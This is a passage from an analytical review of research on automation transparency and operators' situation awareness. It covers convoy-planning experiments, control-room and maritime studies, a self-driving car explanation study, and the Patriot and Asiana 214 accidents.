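People who saw no reasons rejected 83% of the wrong advice in this experiment, compared with 46% in the other one. They may not have needed RoboLeader's reasons because they could already learn enough from the map. But they also rejected nearly a third of the right advice, compared with 7% in the other experiment. The two experiments used different people, and the decisions in the high-information one were harder, so the extra information may not be the only cause of the differences. Still, the results suggest that giving operators more to think about can make them disagree with an AI more often, whether it is right or wrong.

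In the simulated Mars landing, by contrast, showing people the conditions reduced their acceptance of wrong advice without making them reject more of the right advice. The results may differ because the Mars conditions pointed fairly clearly to one answer. A convoy commander choosing between a route with a possible bomb and one with dense fog and a sniper can reasonably disagree with the weights the agent gives these dangers.

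Wright and colleagues conclude that showing the age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, but the evidence is weak. The group that saw the report's age accepted an average of 1.5 of the 6 wrong suggestions, compared with 1.0 and 0.9 in the other groups, and the differences were not significant.

### Plans for several vehicles

Other experiments have asked people to judge an agent's plans for several unmanned vehicles at once. Wright and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Mercado and colleagues, access to the agent's reasoning improved performance and helped people decide when to trust the agent, without increasing response time or workload. These results agree with those of the low-information RoboLeader experiment.

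One weakness of the RoboLeader experiments, which similar studies can avoid, is that Wright and colleagues treated short decision times as a possible sign of complacency. An operator may also decide quickly because she has understood the situation at once. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) included a more direct measure by recording how often people verified the automation's output. This helps distinguish operators who accept advice quickly after opening the right screen from those who accept it just as quickly without looking.

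The other weakness of the RoboLeader experiments is that each participant saw only one kind of display. With 20 people per group, a few unusually able participants can change the result. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, each participant managed uninhabited vehicles with both a low-transparency and a high-transparency display, so each person's results could be compared across the two. But participants who have seen an agent's reasoning may remember it when they switch to the low-transparency display.

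### Nuclear control rooms

In Jamieson and Skraaning's 2019 simulator experiment, described earlier, trained nuclear operators did not perform significantly worse after a failure when more of a procedure was automated. The experiment did not compare displays of the machine's reasoning, so it can't show whether transparency helps such operators.

Skraaning and Jamieson, among others, have argued that results from convoy studies may not carry over to a nuclear plant, because transparency takes a different form there. RoboLeader gives separate pieces of advice, each of which can come with a reason. A system that works through a long procedure takes many small actions, and its operator mainly needs to see which step it has reached, which valve it will move next and what would make it stop. Explaining every step could make the important explanation hard to notice. An experienced operator will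 also know the reasons for most steps already, since they follow from the procedure she trained on.

### A simulated chemical plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI support system with more traditional aids. The study divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups, and each group dealt with three safety-related events in a simulated formaldehyde plant.

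The plant had 80 alarms, and the researchers simulated the floods of alarms that can confuse operators in a real emergency. The prioritised design coloured each alarm yellow, orange or red by urgency, while the other design showed all alarms in white. Instructions also came in different formats. A paper booklet listed the steps for each alarm, with coloured tags for finding the right page. In a screen version, operators clicked on a section of the plant and then on the alarm to see the same kind of steps. The AI version recommended actions using a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely different causes and effects are, and a reinforcement learning model, which learns from the results of its actions.

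Amazu and colleagues tested participants with SPAM-style questions during the task, collected self-ratings with the SART and a workload questionnaire, and recorded eye movements and physical signs of stress. The published results concern participants' opinions, and the researchers left the effects on awareness and performance for later analysis. People with prioritised alarms and the paper booklet rated their procedures as slightly more helpful, on average, than the other groups did. Their ratings of the alarm priorities also stayed the same across the three events, while the other groups' ratings changed.

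This finding is a reason not to assume that operators will prefer AI support to a booklet, but it doesn't show which leads to better understanding. Operators may rate a booklet highly because it is familiar or because they can see every step at once. The study's four groups also can't cover all six combinations of two alarm designs and three formats, so later analysis can't fully determine whether coloured alarms help as much with AI support as with paper.

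Other control-room research also relies heavily on participants' opinions. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 recent studies in detail. Twenty addressed situation awareness and 7 addressed explainability, but only 3 covered both along with trust. Researchers often measured explainability by asking people to rate it. Only 11 of the 25 studies took a user-centred approach to assessment. The review classes both SPAM and SART as measures of perceived awareness, although SPAM's questions have answers that researchers can check. Grouping them this way makes it harder to tell from a summary whether a study tested understanding.

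### Navigators and collision avoidance

Professional seafarers took part in two studies of AI that helps ships avoid collisions. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting, but not mental workload. It concludes that insight into an autonomous system's reasoning is important for supervising it safely. The participants' professional experience makes this evidence valuable, but interpreting a display is only part of an officer's work on the bridge, which also includes using the radio, working with the crew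 and steering the ship.

The newer study, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), is a survey that received 66 complete responses between December 2025 and April 2026. About half came from captains or officers of the watch, and the researchers had also invited nautical students. Participants looked at still images of charts and ship positions, described what they would do, and then saw the same images again with advice from a "maritime assistant". The researchers had prepared all the images in advance, so no AI produced the advice, and they made sure it was always right.

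The assistant's explanations were scores for how much the ship's speed and rudder had contributed to its decision. Participants mostly disagreed that its output was hard to understand. These were self-ratings, however, and a captain could find two scores easy to read without learning why the assistant recommended a turn. To check the advice, she would need to know which collision rule the assistant had applied and which ship it had classified as having to give way.

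The survey included a rough test of comprehension, in which Jirak and colleagues compared participants' descriptions of each situation with an experienced captain's interpretation. The descriptions generally agreed with the captain's. But none of the images was designed to mislead, and the researchers don't report whether the explanations improved anyone's assessment. Participants also tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant, which may mean that they already knew what to do and the explanation added little.

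One survey item shows why opinions about predictability can't replace a projection test. Participants rated the statement that the assistant's outputs were "very predictable". These ratings went down as the other favourable ratings went up, so the researchers reversed them before combining the scores, which gave a lower total to participants who found the assistant predictable. Some participants may have taken "predictable" to mean that the assistant told them nothing new. Asking them to predict its advice for a new encounter would have avoided the problem.

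The open answers are more informative. Several participants thought the assistant could support situation awareness or give young officers confidence, while others feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. One wrote that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself". These are informed predictions about the out-of-the-loop problem, but a survey in which the assistant never makes a mistake can't test them.

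### Pooled results

Reviews of transparency are more favourable than the mixed results above. Bhaskara, in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed studies of how transparency affects performance, response time, situation awareness and workload. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, assessed the benefits statistically. Later researchers cite both for the conclusion that more transparency can go with more accurate use of automation, without slowing people down or making them feel more burdened.

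Rajabiyazdi draws a more cautious conclusion in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. In one analysis of ten studies, the data did not justify concluding that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since ten studies may be too few to detect a modest benefit, and a display that helps in one task and hurts in another can have an average effect near zero. The two conclusions are compatible, because transparency can make people better at using an AI without reliably improving their overall results.

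The RoboLeader data show how this can happen. In the low-information experiment, where RoboLeader was right two times out of three, seeing the reason raised the share of correct decisions from 78% to 87%. Suppose instead that RoboLeader had been right 95% of the time, and that people had accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice at the same rates as before:

| Display | Correct decisions if the agent is right 95% of the time |
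|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.46 = 91% |
| Recommendation and reason | 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 91% |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.56 = 92% |

Averaging the results for right and wrong advice hides the benefit of showing the reason. The display with the age of the report has a slightly higher average, although people who saw it caught only 56% of the agent's errors, compared with 81% for people who saw the reason alone. The differences in how often people accepted right advice were too small to be significant, so the ranking means little. But a pooled average can hide overreliance, just as a single operator's joint accuracy can, so reviewers need to pool the results for wrong advice separately.

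### Workload and reading costs

People in the RoboLeader experiments did not report a higher workload when the system was more transparent. In the high-information experiment, average workload ratings were 67 without reasons, 63 with reasons, and 61 with reasons and the age of the report, but the differences were not significant. Pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were slightly smaller on average when RoboLeader gave reasons. A good reason can save an operator the work of finding it herself, which may offset the effort of reading it.

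People in the high-information experiment took about 12.5 seconds to decide when they had reasons to read, compared with 10.9 seconds when they had none, though this difference wasn't significant either. The simulation also made it less risky to spend time reading than it would be in a real convoy. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, after which the convoy stopped and waited for their decision. On a real road, traffic and attackers would keep moving, and reading a message would take time away from watching the cameras.

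Extra information can worsen performance on another task even if workload ratings don't change. Participants in the high-information experiment spotted about 48 threats on average when they saw reasons, but 40 when they also saw the age of each report (p = 0.052). Wright and colleagues suspect that the extra information overwhelmed them. The simulation paused for the decision itself, so reading time probably doesn't explain much of the difference, which may be due to chance. Still, an organisation that tested a new display only on the decisions it was meant to support would miss such a loss.

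Extra text has a similar effect when it hides the part an operator needs. In the high-information experiment, RoboLeader's messages covered every danger on both routes, most of which the map already showed. A display could instead mention only the danger that decided the choice of route and let operators open the rest if they want to.

Ability and experience also affect the balance. In the low-information experiment, people who were good at mentally rotating objects made better decisions than others only in the group that saw the reason. In the high-information experiment, people with poorer working memory accepted more wrong advice. Experts may gain less from explanations, like the skilled Minecraft players who were slower with them than without them. An experienced navigator may still need a display to show that the assistant hasn't detected a fishing boat, though she doesn't need it to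 explain why the ship should turn to starboard.

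## Evidence from real use and from accidents

In a simulator, operators know that nobody can get hurt, and researchers have usually decided in advance when the AI will fail. Real equipment fails in ways nobody planned. These failures test operators' understanding more realistically, but they are harder to study. Researchers have studied them with a self-driving car on a test track. After fatal accidents, official investigators have reconstructed what military crews and airline pilots believed about their equipment.

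### A planner that names its reasons

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues added explanations to a robotaxi in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, September 2026). The car belonged to Motional, which develops self-driving vehicles. A neural network trained on 80 hours of human driving planned the car's route from moment to moment. It scored 146 possible paths by how much each resembled human driving and picked the one with the highest score. Engineers could read the scores but not the reasons for them.

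The researchers replaced the layer that computes the score with two new ones. The first rates each path on eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second computes the score from these ratings alone:

scene and possible path → concept ratings → score → choice of path

The researchers trained both layers together to assign the right concepts and to make the same choices as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the new version drove about as well as the old one. A screen in the car showed the ratings as percentages.

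Kenny and colleagues call these explanations "causally faithful" because the final layer uses only the ratings. This is an advantage over explanation methods like LIME, but a rating's name can still be misleading. On test data, the concept ratings had an average accuracy of 54%. The network detected 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but when it reported a concept, it was right only 23% of the time. The rating for a stopped vehicle can therefore cause a stop even if the road is empty. The ratings probably also carry information beyond what their names describe, since a handful of yes-or-no facts about a scene would hardly be enough to rank 146 paths through it.

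Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate concepts can be especially useful, because a concept that the network can't recognise may be the reason the car fails. This argument works well for engineers, who can study the recordings afterwards, but a driver in fog has only a moment to decide whether the stopped vehicle on the screen is real.

### Three surprises on a test track

On a private track, a safety driver switched on the self-driving mode and took over if the car drove unsafely. A support engineer and a researcher rode along. The researchers planned only the outline of each day, so the surprises were unplanned. The drivers said what they were thinking before and after considering the explanations. The tests predate the *Nature* paper, since *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of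 it, already described the first episode below.

In that episode, the car kept stopping just before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high rating for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver steered the car further away from them manually and switched the self-driving mode back on. The rating fell and the car drove on.

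This episode used a variant of the network in which the concept ratings run alongside the original scoring layer and don't determine the car's choice, so the explanation could have been wrong about the cause. The driver's test supports the explanation, though moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else on the track.

Elsewhere the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. But the rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. This was a cleaner test because only the cone had changed. The result ruled out the driver's explanation and was consistent with the one on the screen. However, the display did not show why the network detected a vehicle there, so the driver could predict another stop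 at this spot but not where else the car might stop for the same reason.

The third episode involved a cyclist, and the car stopped safely every time. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the driver assumed that it had stopped because it had detected the cyclist. The rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. When the driver noticed this, they began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Engineers later found that the planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one, but a separate emergency system had braked each time.

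The cyclist episode is the most relevant to operators whose AI usually gets good results. Nothing in the car's behaviour suggested a fault, so a driver who judged it by its results would have become more confident with every stop. The low rating prompted more caution, which turned out to be justified. But the driver didn't learn about the emergency system from the rating, which could also have meant that the display was bad at labelling cyclists.

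These three episodes had no comparison group, and the driver had an engineer and a researcher in the car. A driver alone in traffic couldn't move a cone to test an explanation, and might not look at the screen.

### The same events on video

Kenny and colleagues tested whether other people would draw the same conclusions by showing recordings of the three episodes to nine Motional drivers and test engineers and to 30 laypeople recruited online. Participants first watched each recording without the explanation, chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and rated their confidence. They then watched it with the explanation and answered again.

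Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 laypeople improved on the question about reasons, meaning that they switched to the right reason, became more confident in it, or became less confident in the wrong one. In both groups, people whose choice of reason improved also tended to make better predictions. This is evidence that the questions about reasons and predictions measure something in common.

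This result is weaker evidence that the explanations gave people a better mental model. Someone who has just read "close to another vehicle" can easily pick the parked cars as the reason when there are only two options. Everyone also watched the explained version second, and no group watched the plain recording twice, so seeing the event again may have helped. The predictions are a better test than the choice of reason, but each was about the event that the explanation had just described.

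### Freeze probes on film from Las Vegas

The largest part of the study used freeze probes on recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. For safety, a human drove the car while the network ran in the background. The researchers picked six clips in which the car did something surprising, such as stopping unnecessarily, and six in which it did not. They recruited 100 US residents online and analysed the answers of 99. Of these, 51 saw the concept ratings and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead. After each clip, the screen went black and participants answered six two-option questions, four on perception, one on comprehension and one on projection.

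The table gives the difference between the groups as Cohen's *d*, the gap between their averages in standard deviations. The middle column converts it into the chance that a random person who saw the ratings would outscore a random person who didn't, assuming normally distributed scores. If the groups didn't differ, this chance would be 50%.

| | *d*, surprising clips | Chance of a higher score, surprising clips | *d*, unsurprising clips |
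|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 82% | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | 76% | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | 67% | −0.14 |

All three differences for the surprising clips were statistically significant. The benefit was smallest for projection (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.01), so the true effect there could be quite small. The perception questions were about the inputs to the car's planner. People who saw the ratings had some of this information on their screens, so their advantage on those questions is unsurprising.

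None of the differences for the unsurprising clips was significant after correction for the number of tests. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no harm in routine driving, but this isn't justified, because people who saw the ratings scored half a standard deviation lower on comprehension. That gap is nearly as large as their advantage in projection on the surprising clips, and given the group sizes, its p-value before correction would be about 0.01. The gap may be due to chance, but a possible loss of this size matters because most driving is routine. A driver who looks for meaning in every rating could start to misread ordinary stops.

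It is also unclear what counts as a correct answer to the "why" questions, because a person was driving in every clip and the car stopped for that person's reasons. The researchers had looked for moments when the human driving resembled the planner's behaviour on the track. The correct answers were presumably based on what the network registered at those moments, which only one group could see. The study therefore shows that people can use the ratings to answer questions about the network, but not that they would understand a car driving itself through Las Vegas.

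Seven of the nine authors worked for Motional, including its president and chief executive, so the company has an interest in the result. Another team would need to repeat the study with people in a moving car. Even then, the results would apply only partly to decision support, because a safety driver supervises a car that drives itself.

### A wrong symbol on a Patriot screen

In the first weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot missiles. Patriot's radar and computer track and classify objects in the air. On 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. On 2 April, near Karbala in Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

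The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The computer classified objects partly by their flight path, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew's equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted check. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement. US Central Command found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says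 Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

In this case Patriot worked as decision support, because it classified the object and the crew decided to fire. It was close to automation, however, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described the system's operation as "largely automatic". Patriot also did not use modern machine learning, since people had programmed the criteria by hand.

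The crew apparently perceived the symbol correctly but seem to have missed that it meant only that an object matched broad criteria and had not answered. Projection would also have helped. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Anyone interpreting the symbol also had to consider how many friendly aircraft were in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period the Board examined, and Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would display about ten false missile symbols and nine correct ones. More than half of its missile symbols would then be wrong, even though it was right about almost all aircraft.

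The Army had some of the information crews needed to form a better mental model. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that earlier tests had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. Operator training never covered this problem, and users continued to believe the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army instead taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, mostly through what Army investigators called "rote drills". Developers had assumed that operators would compensate for the system's errors, but no one had tested whether they could.

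Narrow training may have made matters worse. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said officers had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles.

It is less clear how much a better-informed crew could have done in the time available. The British inquiry put the time for a decision at about one minute, while Hawley puts it at under ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different things. The crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio link through a neighbouring battery. They might have been able to ask about the track over that link in a minute, but almost certainly not in ten seconds.

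Hawley's team later observed a test of upgraded Patriot software in which simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent". The testers wanted to assess operators mainly with questionnaires. Hawley objected that people new to a system's functions "don't know what they don't know", which also makes self-ratings a poor measure of situation awareness.

### An autothrottle that stayed silent

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing in San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The aircraft's autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, for example to hold a chosen speed. It is automation rather than decision support and used no machine learning. The case is still useful because investigators found out in some detail what the pilot believed about the autothrottle.

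According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. The aircraft was below the altitude set on the control panel, so the system began a climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The speed fell below the correct 137 knots and kept falling. By the time the crew tried to abort the landing, the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away.

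The pilot made two kinds of mistake. The first was a lapse in situation awareness. William Bramble of the NTSB, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said that the pilot had apparently forgotten setting the altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier. The second was an error in his mental model of the autothrottle, which would have been there on every flight. He believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he had moved the levers, and that an automatic "wake-up" feature would in any case keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The feature existed but didn't work in HOLD. Even if he had seen the word HOLD on the display, he might have expected the autothrottle to protect him.

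A third possible escape was to have both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, off at the same time. According to the slides in NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the autothrottle would then have gone back to controlling speed. The crew turned each flight director off, but never had both off at once. Some pilots switched both off and on again as an informal practice, but Boeing's manuals for the 777 didn't mention it.

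FlightGlobal reported that the pilot was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not kept up the speed, and that other 777 and 787 pilots had been similarly confused. Experience on another aircraft could also mislead pilots, because some autothrottles wake up in every mode and others don't, according to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In an Informa Markets article, a participant in the investigation describes asking a United Airlines captain, four years after the crash, whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD with the thrust at idle. The captain got it wrong. This is only an anecdote, but the question is a good test of whether a pilot can predict what the autothrottle will do.

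### What hindsight can establish

After an accident, investigators can often establish what a display showed, what the operators did and what their training had covered. They have much less evidence of what the operators understood at the time. Crew members give their statements afterwards, when they know how the event ended and may fear blame. The Asiana pilot had a reason to say that the machine had surprised him. His account is credible mainly because other pilots, who had not crashed, held the same false belief. There is less evidence about the Patriot crews. Hawley's team read investigation files, interviewed knowledgeable staff and watched training, then inferred what crews in general believed. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to identify exact causes.

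It is easier to show that a pilot held a false belief than to show that the belief caused the accident. If many 777 pilots misunderstood HOLD and nearly all landed safely, the misunderstanding alone rarely leads to a crash. The NTSB also blamed poor airspeed monitoring, fatigue, inadequate supervision and a late decision to abort the landing. A pilot who held the same false belief but watched the airspeed could have added thrust by hand.

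Warnings look clearer after an accident, when everyone knows which ones mattered. AINonline (2014) reports that Boeing told investigators "numerous cues" had alerted the crew to the falling speed and the wrong thrust setting. Boeing had an interest in saying so, since the NTSB counted its documentation among the contributing factors. The cues were real, but a list made afterwards leaves out everything else that competed for the pilots' attention. Hawley says his team tried to avoid hindsight bias, yet he writes that the Army had reached a point where the Patriot shootdowns were "almost inevitable". Some such accident may have been likely, given the millions of possible encounters between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, but that doesn't mean a particular crew was likely to fire on a particular aircraft.

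Accident files also leave out the cases needed for comparison. A Patriot crew that doubted a symbol and held its fire would probably not have prompted an inquiry, whether it understood the classification criteria or was just slow. The files also don't record how many crews trusted the system blindly and were right to fire. Two shootdowns in 11 engagements is a record of outcomes, so it can't be used to calculate how many crews understood their equipment.

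Once investigators find a misunderstanding, they can check whether operators who have had no accident share it. An airline could ask all its 777 pilots what the autothrottle will do in HOLD with the thrust at idle, and compare their answers with the aircraft's actual behaviour. The Army could have shown its crews tracks of descending aircraft with faulty transponders and asked how Patriot would classify them. In both cases, the right answers came from rules that engineers had written down. For the self-driving car, however, no one could say why it had stopped for the cyclist until the team investigated the planner after the tests.
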